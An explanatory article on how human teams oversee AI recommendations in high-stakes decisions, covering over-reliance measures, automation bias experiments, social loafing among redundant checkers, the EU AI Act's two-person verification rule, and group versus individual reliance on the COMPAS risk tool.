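# Human oversight of high-stakes team decisions supported by AI: what the team-level evidence shows about oversight failures

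## What it means for a team to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by people who can influence what the system does, or at least what happens because of its output. A pilot who watches an autopilot exercises it, and so does an official who signs off on a computer's assessment of a claim. Legislators lean on it heavily. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article also forbids users of the system to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.)

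That rule fits an old intuition that more people catch more errors. Teams such as cockpit crews, military command staffs and tumour boards, where cancer specialists decide a patient's treatment, already make many of the highest-stakes decisions. Yet much of the research on AI advice has looked at people working alone, as Chiang, Lu and colleagues observed in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023).

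### A panel of three

Suppose a panel of three officials at a benefits agency decides disability claims. For each claim, an AI system recommends approval or denial. The officials, who also have the claimant's file, accept or override the recommendation, and all three must sign the decision.

Signatures alone do not show whether the panel is an effective safeguard. Oversight is real when the people responsible can detect the AI's errors and change the decision when it errs, and nominal when they formally approve decisions but seldom correct the AI's errors. The distinction also matters in law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, contrasts the AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which raises the question of whether a human took part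 at all. The AI Act requires effective oversight, and a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs does not meet that standard.

A deliberating panel is only one way for several people to oversee one system. In a cockpit, two pilots monitor the same automation and instruments. Most of the time they have no decision to make, and their task is to notice when the system has gone wrong or has failed to raise an alarm. In breast screening, one reader and an AI may each assess the images, with a pair or panel reviewing the cases on which they disagree, a step called arbitration. Other cases may also go to arbitration under local rules. If arbitration covers only disagreements, it cannot correct a mistake that the reader and the AI both make, because the arbitrators never see the case.

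### Counting the errors

Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI recommendations that a person or team accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones they reject. Chiang and colleagues used these same measures for their groups. Suppose the claims panel handles 100 cases, the AI is wrong in 10 of them, and the panel overrides 15 recommendations, of which 4 were wrong. The panel accepted 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, so its over-reliance is 60%. It rejected 11 of the 90 correct ones, so its under-reliance is about 12%.

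| | Panel accepts | Panel overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 79 | 11 | 90 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The panel agrees with the AI in 85% of cases. It follows the AI in 6 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and overrules it in 11 of the 90 it gets right, an under-reliance rate of about 12%. The panel decides 83 cases correctly, 79 by agreeing with the AI and 4 by overruling it. The AI alone would have decided 90 correctly, so the agency would have made seven fewer mistakes without the panel.

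These officials review the AI's recommendations rather than rubber-stamp them, and they have some discrimination (the ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones). Four of their 15 overrides landed on the AI's errors, whereas 15 picked at random would have hit one or two on average. They still do worse than the AI alone because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong recommendation gains one correct decision and overriding a correct one loses one. A panel therefore beats its AI only if more than half of its overrides land on the AI's errors, and here 27% do. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same problem, in which people step in to improve the decisions and spoil some of them.

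No one could have learned any of this from the agreement rate. A panel that overrode all ten wrong recommendations and five correct ones would also agree with the AI 85% of the time, and it would be right in 95 cases. A panel that instead overrode fifteen correct recommendations would be right in 75. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

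Accuracy is also a limited measure because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the AI's ten errors are all refusals of valid claims, and the panel's eleven needless overrides all grant claims that should have failed. The panel then corrects four wrongful refusals but adds eleven undue payments. It is worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.75 times as bad as an undue payment, and many people would accept that it is. An agency has to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is before it can say whether the panel's 83% accuracy is a failure.

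Published figures for over-reliance also need to be compared with care, because researchers use different denominators. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only in cases where the human's own recommendation differs from the AI's, arguing that reliance has no definite level when the two agree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out correct. By this measure, the claims panel's over-reliance could be far below 60%. Suppose the panel would have decided 80 of its 100 cases correctly unaided, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation in two of them. Its over-reliance would then be 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The figures differ because the 60% includes errors the officials would have made without any AI, and the denominator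 of the 2.5% includes many cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

### Automation bias

Over-reliance is a count of the wrong recommendations the panel accepts, whatever the reason. The officials may have read the whole file and misjudged it, or they may have used the recommendation instead of reading the file. The second case is automation bias, which means using an automated cue instead of checking the other available information.

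*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, separates two kinds of error that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the panel might overlook missing evidence in a claim because the agency's AI, which normally marks such gaps, did not mark this one. A commission error is following a wrong automated directive although other information contradicts it, as when the panel follows the AI's recommendation to refuse a claim that a specialist's letter in the file supports.

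Skitka tested 80 students, one at a time, on a simulated flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The aid missed six events, and the students who had it overlooked 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students working without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, although Skitka's team had told them that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always accurate. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students gave more correct responses, about 89 against 84, so the total alone would not have revealed these errors.

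These were students working alone, and the aid was much simpler than a modern AI system. Still, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. It can also affect whole organisations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how errors in the UK Post Office's accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people were more willing to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was at fault.

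### What overseers need

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to see the risk and how to avert it, be able to decide and follow through (which an exhausted or bored person may not be), and want to reduce the risk. The definition cannot be used to certify a panel in advance, because it does not specify how much knowledge is enough. When the claims panel misses six errors out of ten, one can always say afterwards that its members did not know enough. Sterz and colleagues concede that the conditions are vague, but defend this because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power.

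In more practical terms, a panel needs competence, time, authority, a reason to make the effort, and information that does not come from the AI. It can lose any of these and still have all three members sign.

Information is the first thing the officials lose when the agency replaces the file with an AI-written summary to save reading time. If the AI overlooked the specialist's letter, the officials will miss it too. Even with the full file, people who have already seen the system's answer tend to notice the evidence that fits it, as Sterz and colleagues point out.

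Competence fades more slowly, but an official who has only approved recommendations for three years may no longer be able to assess a claim from scratch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, sets the demanding standard that reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and should practise doing so on a schedule.

A team that reviews a hundred claims in a two-hour meeting has 72 seconds to read, discuss and sign each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

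An interface can appear to give people authority they don't have in practice. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Another example would be an override button that sends the claim to a manager who routinely restores the AI's answer. Even when the button works, officials may face repercussions for using it. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the ability to act without fear of repercussions among what operators need.

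An overseer's reason to make an effort is probably the hardest condition to maintain, because a good AI weakens it. After two hundred correct recommendations, reading the next file closely feels pointless. Sterz and colleagues borrow the term "learned carelessness" for the inattention that results. Making people answer for their decisions may help, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can also backfire. If an override requires a written report and an approval does not, an official who has a doubt but can't readily explain it will approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well, which at least stops approval from being the easier option.

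All of these conditions apply to a single person. Sterz and colleagues say their account of responsibility leaves out groups for simplicity but could be extended to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds coordination as a condition when several people share the oversight. Three competent, rested and conscientious officials can still fail if each assumes another has read the medical annex.

### Why results on individuals do not carry over

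Suppose experiments had shown that each official, working alone, catches 40% of the AI's errors and needlessly overrides 12% of its correct recommendations. Suppose also that the three officials on the panel judge independently. If one objection is enough to override, the panel catches 78% of the errors (1 − 0.6³) but also overrides 32% of the correct recommendations (1 − 0.88³). If an override takes a majority, the panel catches 35% of the errors, fewer than one official alone, and needlessly overrides about 4% of the correct recommendations. If all three must object, it catches 6% of the errors. The same three officials can therefore catch most of the errors or very few, depending on the voting rule, which experiments on individuals don't test.

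The formulas also assume that members do not influence one another. In practice, members can correct each other. If one has seen the specialist's letter and mentions it, the other two may change their minds, which can raise the panel's performance above anything the formulas predict. Members can also copy each other. If two officials go along with whoever speaks first, the panel's catch rate falls back to 40%, the same as one person's. Members may also leave the work to each other, either through social loafing (putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone) or because each feels less responsible when others share the decision.

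An AI can also change how the members of a group work with each other. In the chat logs of Chiang and colleagues, some groups that could not agree used the AI's recommendation to break the tie, and one member proposed to "just go with the machine". In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) suspects that, over time, professionals who can consult a confident-looking system stop asking their colleagues for advice and so lose some of the expertise that oversight depends on. She offers this as theory and does not measure it in working teams.

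The few studies that directly compare teams with individuals differ on which are more prone to over-rely on automated advice. Chiang and colleagues had online workers predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a real risk-assessment algorithm. Over-reliance was 68% in 92 groups of two or three people and 53% in 93 individuals. Under-reliance was 24% in groups and 37% in individuals, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Skitka compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone on the flight simulation and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found less automation bias in groups of four solving logic puzzles than in individuals. It had only six groups, far too few to overturn the larger studies, but the type of task might matter, because a member who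 has solved a logic puzzle can often show the others why the answer is right, which is harder to do when predicting crime.

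## Adding a second person to check the AI

If one official misses one in ten of the AI's errors, two equally good officials should both miss the same error only one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10), and three should all miss it one time in a thousand. Engineers use this calculation when they install backup components. Many safety analysts recommend the same approach for people, called human redundancy (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*). More than one person does the same checking task, so that one can catch what another misses.

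The multiplication holds only if the officials' misses are independent and each official works as hard as they would alone. Unlike a backup pump, which runs the same with or without another pump beside it, an official who knows that a colleague will also read the file may skim it. Two officials with the same training, reading the same file, may well miss the same forged letter.

### How the gain disappears

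Suppose an official working alone catches 60 of every 100 errors the AI makes. The agency adds a colleague, both relax a little, and each now catches 45. If their misses are independent, both miss about 30 of the 100 (0.55 × 0.55), so the pair catches about 70. That is more than one official catches alone, but well below the 84 that two people would catch at full effort.

Some errors may be hard for anybody to catch, because the letter is a good forgery or the page that would have exposed the mistake is missing from the file. When one official misses such an error, the other is more likely to miss it too. If both miss the same 40 of the 100 instead of 30, the pair catches 60, which is no more than one official caught alone.

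The two officials' misses don't have to overlap much for both to miss 40% of errors. Correlation measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means that one official's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 means that the two miss exactly the same errors. When each official misses 55% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.55² + *r* × 0.55 × 0.45, where *r* is the correlation. That share reaches 0.40 when *r* is about 0.39.

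If one objection is enough to stop a decision, shared blind spots alone can't make a pair worse than a single checker. Two officials who each still catch 60% of errors, and who miss exactly the same ones, catch 60% together, so the agency gains nothing from the second salary. The pair can do worse than a single checker if both officials reduce their effort. If each official's catch rate fell below about 37%, the pair would catch fewer errors than one diligent official, even if their misses were fully independent. At 45% each, the pair would also catch fewer if the correlation between their misses were above 0.39.

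Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each official objects to 12% of the correct recommendations, as on the claims panel, two officials working independently will delay about 23% of them.

### Why not add a third, or a tenth?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure.

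An added component can bring a fault that disables everything else. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, gives the example of aircraft, where a second engine protects against the failure of the first, but every extra engine can also catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, an added guard can be an insider who works for the attackers. Sagan's next reason is shirking. Guards who know that others are on duty may leave the work to them. The last reason is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes bigger risks. For example, a benefits agency might double the daily caseload once two people check each claim.

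To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In a reply, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on that choice. He let each added guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and then by only 5%. Under the three assumptions, the chance that at least one guard does the job is:

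| Number of people | Each loses 15 points per added person (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current level (Bunn) | Each loses 5% of current level (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two people do better than one in every column. The columns differ from the third person onwards, and by the sixth the gap is very large. All three assume that each person misses errors independently of the others, so they overstate how well larger groups do.

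Bunn thought the collapse to zero implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the other five useless. He also suggested that a larger force can improve individual performance, because guards who might flee if they expected to be overrun will probably fight if they expect to win. An official who doubts the AI might similarly be more willing to object with a colleague's support. But Bunn also listed practical ways in which a hasty expansion can lower quality, such as longer hours for existing staff and less training for new recruits. An agency that has to find a second checker for every claim within its current budget could easily face both problems.

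Bunn's main complaint was that nobody had measured any of this. He wanted data from exercises in which mock attackers test real guards. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that insiders could make security fall as the guard force grew, while shirking made the force inefficient and worsened the insider problem. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. Researchers have come closer to what Bunn asked for in experiments on people who check automated systems.

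### Two-person crews in a flight simulation

Two-person crews could have done better or worse than people working alone in Skitka's comparison. People often perform better in company, at least on tasks they know well. But Skitka also cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

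Of the 144 students in Skitka's experiment, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. They did the same simulated flight task, with the same kind of automated aid, as the 80 students Skitka tested one at a time. In each pair, the pilot steered with a joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same instruments and also worked through a set of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Each pair and each student working alone again had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error.

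Across all conditions, the crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The second person made no significant difference to either number.

That is far from what the redundancy calculation predicts. If people working alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events, two independent monitors would both have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the researchers would very likely have detected an improvement that large. They might not have detected a smaller one, of perhaps half an error per crew, so the experiment rules out the full predicted benefit but doesn't show that adding a second person has no benefit.

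It also doesn't show why the co-pilots helped so little. They had arithmetic to do, so like real co-pilots, they weren't full-time checkers. When a co-pilot did notice a problem, the pilot still had to act on it. The experimenters also didn't record how often each person looked at the instruments, and Cymek and colleagues point out that without such a record, nobody can tell whether the crew members were loafing.

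Skitka's group tried two other remedies in the same experiment. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, but this had no effect. The group also varied the training. Crews told only that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments made 3.84 commission errors on average. Crews told that they must check made 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Crews that also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes made 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

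A short explanation of the problem helped more than adding a second person, although crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version of the study (2000). A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong directive can prompt people to remember their training, but they get no prompt when the aid fails to announce an event.

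These were students with a few minutes' practice. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested professional pilots in two-person crews, and they showed automation bias too. The study shows that neither professional experience nor a second pilot gets rid of the bias. Cymek and colleagues also cite it as further evidence that crews do no better than individuals, but it is weak evidence for that because, as Skitka notes, it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

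### Measuring how hard people check

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin built a task that records how much effort people put into checking, which the crew study did not. The participant runs a simulated chemical plant. Ordering chemicals and changing coolant keep the participant busy while they also supervise an automated system that diagnoses the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis, the participant has to click open two readings and compare them with it. Checking is optional, and a chamber disappears from the screen after five seconds without a click. The computer logs every check the participant makes or skips.

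In the first of these experiments, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found social loafing, in that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less than people who believed they were alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, repeated the result with 46 participants and found that those with a supposed partner were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

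A pair can still do better than one person even if both members loaf. In the example of the two officials, two people at 45% can beat one at 60%. Neither of these experiments compared a pair's combined work with one person's, and the people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better.

Cymek and colleagues set out to make that comparison with 36 people, all but one of them students. They told some participants that they shared the monitoring job with the person at the next workstation. The experimenters introduced the partners, said that only the team's result would count, then separated them with a movable wall and forbade them to talk. In fact, each person did the task independently, and the researchers combined the two logs afterwards.

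Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112.28 on average, and people with a partner each checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. Pairs covered 125 diagnoses, counting those that at least one partner checked. The difference between pairs and people working alone was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel out the gain from a second person.

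Their numbers don't quite support that. If two people had each checked 78% of the diagnoses, as the solo participants did, and picked them independently, they would have covered about 137 of the 144, but the pairs covered 125. On the raw figures, loafing removed about half of the expected gain of 25 checks, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the remaining half was real or due to chance. Partners who each checked 59% of the diagnoses at random would have covered about 120 between them, so the pairs' checks overlapped no more than chance would predict, and lower effort accounts for the whole loss.

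The Berlin study is one of the few to measure how much less each person contributes when a second person is added, a figure Sagan and Bunn had to guess. In Sagan's illustration, adding a second guard makes each guard 20% less effective, and in Bunn's milder versions the drop is 15% or 5%. Participants in Berlin each did about 25% less checking when they had a partner.

The trend over time is more worrying than the averages. In roughly the first eight minutes, the pairs did better than the people working alone. After that, the people working alone checked more and more, those in pairs checked slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost vanished. The session lasted 48 minutes. A claims officer has years to learn that a colleague will probably catch what they miss, so their checking may decline further.

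Cymek and colleagues draw on Karau and Williams's explanation of loafing, which holds that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to matter. One diligent person could have made every check in this task, so each partner had reason to think their own checks were unnecessary. On questionnaires, participants with a partner reported feeling less solely responsible for the monitoring, but no less motivated, than those without one. Asking checkers whether they are trying hard will therefore probably not reveal loafing.

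The findings so far are about how people check automation, not how many errors they catch. The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, because the researchers wanted participants to trust it as they would a real, highly reliable system. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring task and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

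If each person catches a quarter fewer errors when working in a pair, a second checker can add nothing, even without shared blind spots, when the lone checker is good enough. For example, if a lone checker catches eight of every nine errors, each person in the pair would catch six and miss three. If their misses are independent, both would miss one error in nine, the same as the lone checker. If the lone checker catches only 60%, the pair still catches more after the same drop. Loafing is therefore most likely to cancel the benefit of a second person where individual checkers were already careful.

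### Telling people their own results

In the 2018 experiments, some of the people with partners expected feedback on their individual performance at the end. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than a single person. Manzey and colleagues had already found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing.

Expecting feedback was enough to produce the improvement, since the feedback itself was due only after the work was over. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the computer has a record of which diagnoses were wrong and who checked them. A benefits agency often doesn't know which recommendations were wrong until an appeal succeeds, perhaps a year later. It could instead log which documents each official opened, but officials who know this can open them without reading them. A better way is to plant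 a few claims with known errors and tell each official how many they caught.

It is uncertain how far the Berlin results apply to working teams, and they could overstate or understate loafing at work. Nearly all of the participants in 2016 were students with no stake in the plant, whereas a radiographer or a pilot has professional pride and could lose a licence. But the students also knew that researchers were watching. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* describes an experiment that found similar loafing beside a robot. The researchers in that experiment say that being watched makes loafing hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and they expect a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. No experiment in the Berlin series tested that on the job.

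The Berlin partners also worked at the same time and could not see each other's results. In most offices, the second check comes after the first, on a file a colleague has already signed. The second official then knows both that a colleague has checked the file and what that colleague concluded, and so has even more reason to skim. Double-checking is routine in high-consequence industries, but the evidence for it is limited, and studies have not shown that two people detect more errors than one.

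### The EU's two-person rule

EU law nevertheless requires a second human check in one case. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, two people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these fields, where it may get someone arrested or turned away at a border, so the rule's value depends a good deal on how freely governments use the exemption.

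The rule is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act after delays to the technical standards that companies need to comply. The human oversight requirements for biometric systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

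Because both people have to confirm a match, either of them can stop a false one. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and a single verifier would catch 60 of them, leaving 40 innocent people wrongly matched. Two verifiers working at full effort would leave 16 if their misses were independent. If each verifier's catch rate fell by a quarter, as in Berlin, they would leave 30. If their misses also had a correlation of 0.39, they would leave 40, the same number as one verifier would. Some correlation seems likely, because both people look at the same two photographs, and a stranger who closely resembles the suspect can fool them both.

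The rule's requirement that verifiers work "separately" should stop one from copying the other, but it won't prevent loafing. The Berlin partners sat on opposite sides of a wall and could not talk, yet their effort still fell because each knew the other was there.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, sets a fairly low bar for the procedure. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. An organisation could therefore comply by having the operator and a colleague each confirm the match. The recital also says that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments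 on whether the oversight works. Two log entries would satisfy a checklist, even if both verifiers had clicked "confirm" without looking.

The same logs would let an operator give individual feedback by inserting known false matches and telling each verifier how many they let through. Article 14(5) doesn't require this feedback, but based on the Berlin evidence, whether the second verifier is worth having may depend on it.

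Article 14(4)(b) may matter just as much. In the European Commission's text, it requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The wording is vague enough that a line in the user manual could satisfy it. If an operator responded by training verifiers properly, however, the training might prevent more false identifications than the second signature does. Acting on a false match is a commission error, and Skitka's crews made fewer of those after learning about automation bias, while having a second crew member did not reduce them.

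Neither provision helps when the system fails to recognise someone it should have, because no match appears on the screen for either verifier to check.

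## Deciding as a group with an AI recommendation

The partners in the Berlin experiments could not talk to each other. Members of most panels can, and discussion might make up for loafing if they correct each other's mistakes. But in what seems to be the first direct comparison for AI recommendations, Chiang and colleagues found that groups were easier for an AI to mislead than individuals. This differs from research on advice from another person, which pairs tend to give less weight than individuals do, apparently because having a partner makes people more confident.

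### Predicting reoffending, alone and in groups

The researchers recruited 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each case, participants saw eight facts about a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, such as age, race, current charge and number of earlier offences, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several US states have used. They then predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years.

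Participants first judged eight practice cases and learned what each defendant had actually gone on to do. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, and participants were right about equally often. They then judged six cases without feedback, with a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. Ninety-three people did these alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, whose members discussed each case in a text chat under animal avatars. A group could move on only when all its members chose the same answer. The researchers had planned groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups as pairs.

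The groups over-relied on COMPAS more than individuals did (68% against 53%) and under-relied on it less (24% against 37%), so their answers matched it more often (73% of cases against 60%). The groups' accuracy was 57.8%, not significantly higher than the individuals' 55.3%.

Some of this agreement doesn't come from following the AI, because people can make the same mistake on their own. In a pilot without COMPAS's predictions, participants were right 47.5% of the time and happened to agree with COMPAS 42.3% of the time. COMPAS was right in 56.7% of the cases. Because the question was yes-or-no, these three figures determine how often people and COMPAS were both wrong. If both were right in a share *a* of cases and both wrong in a share *b*, then *a* + *b* = 0.423. People were right either when COMPAS was also right or when they disagreed with one of its errors, so *a* + (0.433 − *b*) =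 0.475. That makes *b* about 0.19, which means people made the same mistake in about 44% of the cases COMPAS got wrong.

Individuals who saw the predictions accepted 53% of the wrong ones, 9 points more than people would have got wrong without them. Groups accepted 68%, or 24 points more. But no groups did the task without COMPAS, so part of those 24 points could come from discussion. The set-up may also have given COMPAS more weight in the groups, because their chat always opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the prediction. Groups therefore saw it twice and individuals once.

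### Why relying more on the AI barely changed accuracy

The accuracy of an individual or group is the AI's accuracy times the share of correct predictions they accept, plus the AI's error rate times the share of wrong predictions they reject. This gives about 56% for the individuals (0.567 × 0.63 + 0.433 × 0.47) and about 57% for the groups (0.567 × 0.76 + 0.433 × 0.32), both close to the observed accuracy.

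Groups accepted COMPAS's predictions more often than individuals did, but COMPAS was wrong so often that this barely improved their accuracy. Per 100 cases, groups gained about 7.4 correct decisions over individuals by accepting more correct predictions, but lost about 6.5 by accepting more wrong ones. With an AI that was right less than about 54% of the time, groups would have made fewer correct decisions than individuals.

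The same acceptance rates would lead to very different results with a better AI:

| | AI right in 57% of cases | AI right in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 56% | 61% |
| Groups | 57% | 72% |
| AI alone | 57% | 90% |

With the better AI, groups are about 10 percentage points more accurate than individuals but catch fewer of the AI's errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would make 100 mistakes, of which groups would miss 68 and individuals 53. Groups are still more accurate overall because they would needlessly overrule the AI 216 times, compared with 333 for individuals. An agency would choose groups if it looked only at overall accuracy, and individuals if it wanted people who could catch the AI's mistakes. Individuals distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones at least as well as groups do.

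Real acceptance rates would probably shift, because the participants had just watched COMPAS fail on three of eight practice cases. People who had seen it fail once in ten would presumably accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong. Individuals might change more than groups, since they started out more sceptical. The right-hand column therefore illustrates how much the result depends on the AI's accuracy and isn't a forecast.

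### Confidence, fairness and credit

Participants rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but groups were not. When they correctly overruled it, group members averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. This extra confidence would help a supervisor identify correct overrides if groups felt it only when they were right. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in confidence when they overruled COMPAS mistakenly, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the extra confidence is limited to correct overrides.

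Groups also treated Black and White defendants more evenly than individuals did by one measure, accuracy. Individuals were right about 48.4% of the Black defendants and about 62% of the White defendants, while groups were right about 56.9% and 58.7%. Part of the narrowing came from groups being somewhat less accurate on White defendants.

Mistakes can also be unequal even when accuracy is equal. COMPAS wrongly flagged 44.4% of the Black defendants in the study who did not go on to reoffend, and 11.1% of the White ones. False alarms were still more common for Black defendants when people made the decisions, by 12 percentage points for groups and 19 for individuals. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on this measure or on the other three measures of fairness.

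At the end, participants learned how each case turned out and used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame among themselves, the AI and any teammates. When a decision was correct, people who worked alone gave themselves 10% more than an equal share of the credit, while group members gave themselves 1% more. Individuals gave COMPAS 11% less than an equal share, and group members gave it 4% less. These differences came from cases where COMPAS was right. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the AI.

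People may still have felt less responsible for mistakes when in a group, because the measure could easily miss such an effect. An equal share of the blame is half for someone working alone with an AI and a third for a group member, but the researchers scored both as 1. A person who took half the blame alone and a third in a group would therefore show no change.

### The AI as tiebreaker

The way groups discussed COMPAS may explain why they followed it more often. In the chat logs, some groups began by saying whether they agreed with its prediction, then focused on whether the prediction was reasonable. Others looked at the defendant first and cited COMPAS to support a view they already held. Some never mentioned it.

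In one group, one member said, without being sure, that the defendant might reoffend, and another said he would not. A third proposed to "just go with the machine", and the unsure member gave way. In another group, a member objected to a prediction of reoffending because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's recommendation when members hold weak and differing opinions, and reject it when one member objects strongly. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how often groups used COMPAS to settle a disagreement.

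A rough calculation shows that tiebreaking could account for nearly all of the difference. Suppose group members judge independently and are exactly as likely to follow COMPAS as the people who worked alone. Groups of three go with the majority, and pairs that split go with COMPAS. The groups of three would then accept 54% of the wrong predictions, hardly more than individuals. Pairs would accept 78%, because both members have to reject a prediction to overturn it. For the study's mix of 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, this gives 65% over-reliance and 23% under-reliance, compared with the 68% and 24% the researchers observed.

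The close match may be a coincidence. Members' judgements were surely not independent, since some defendants look risky to almost everyone. Pairs who tend to agree also have fewer ties to break. Comparing pairs with groups of three would be a good test, but the published results combine the two group sizes.

One result in the study also counts against the idea that groups used COMPAS to break ties. Participants had made predictions without the AI in an earlier session, and the researchers used these to see how much weight each person gave to a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. In 13 groups, even the two most similar members differed sharply in these weights. These groups matched COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, and were no more accurate. If ties drove groups towards COMPAS, groups whose members think differently should have followed it more.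 Pairs would also have qualified as diverse more easily than groups of three, which makes the result even harder to explain by tiebreaking. However, the researchers warn against reading much into a comparison with only 13 diverse groups.

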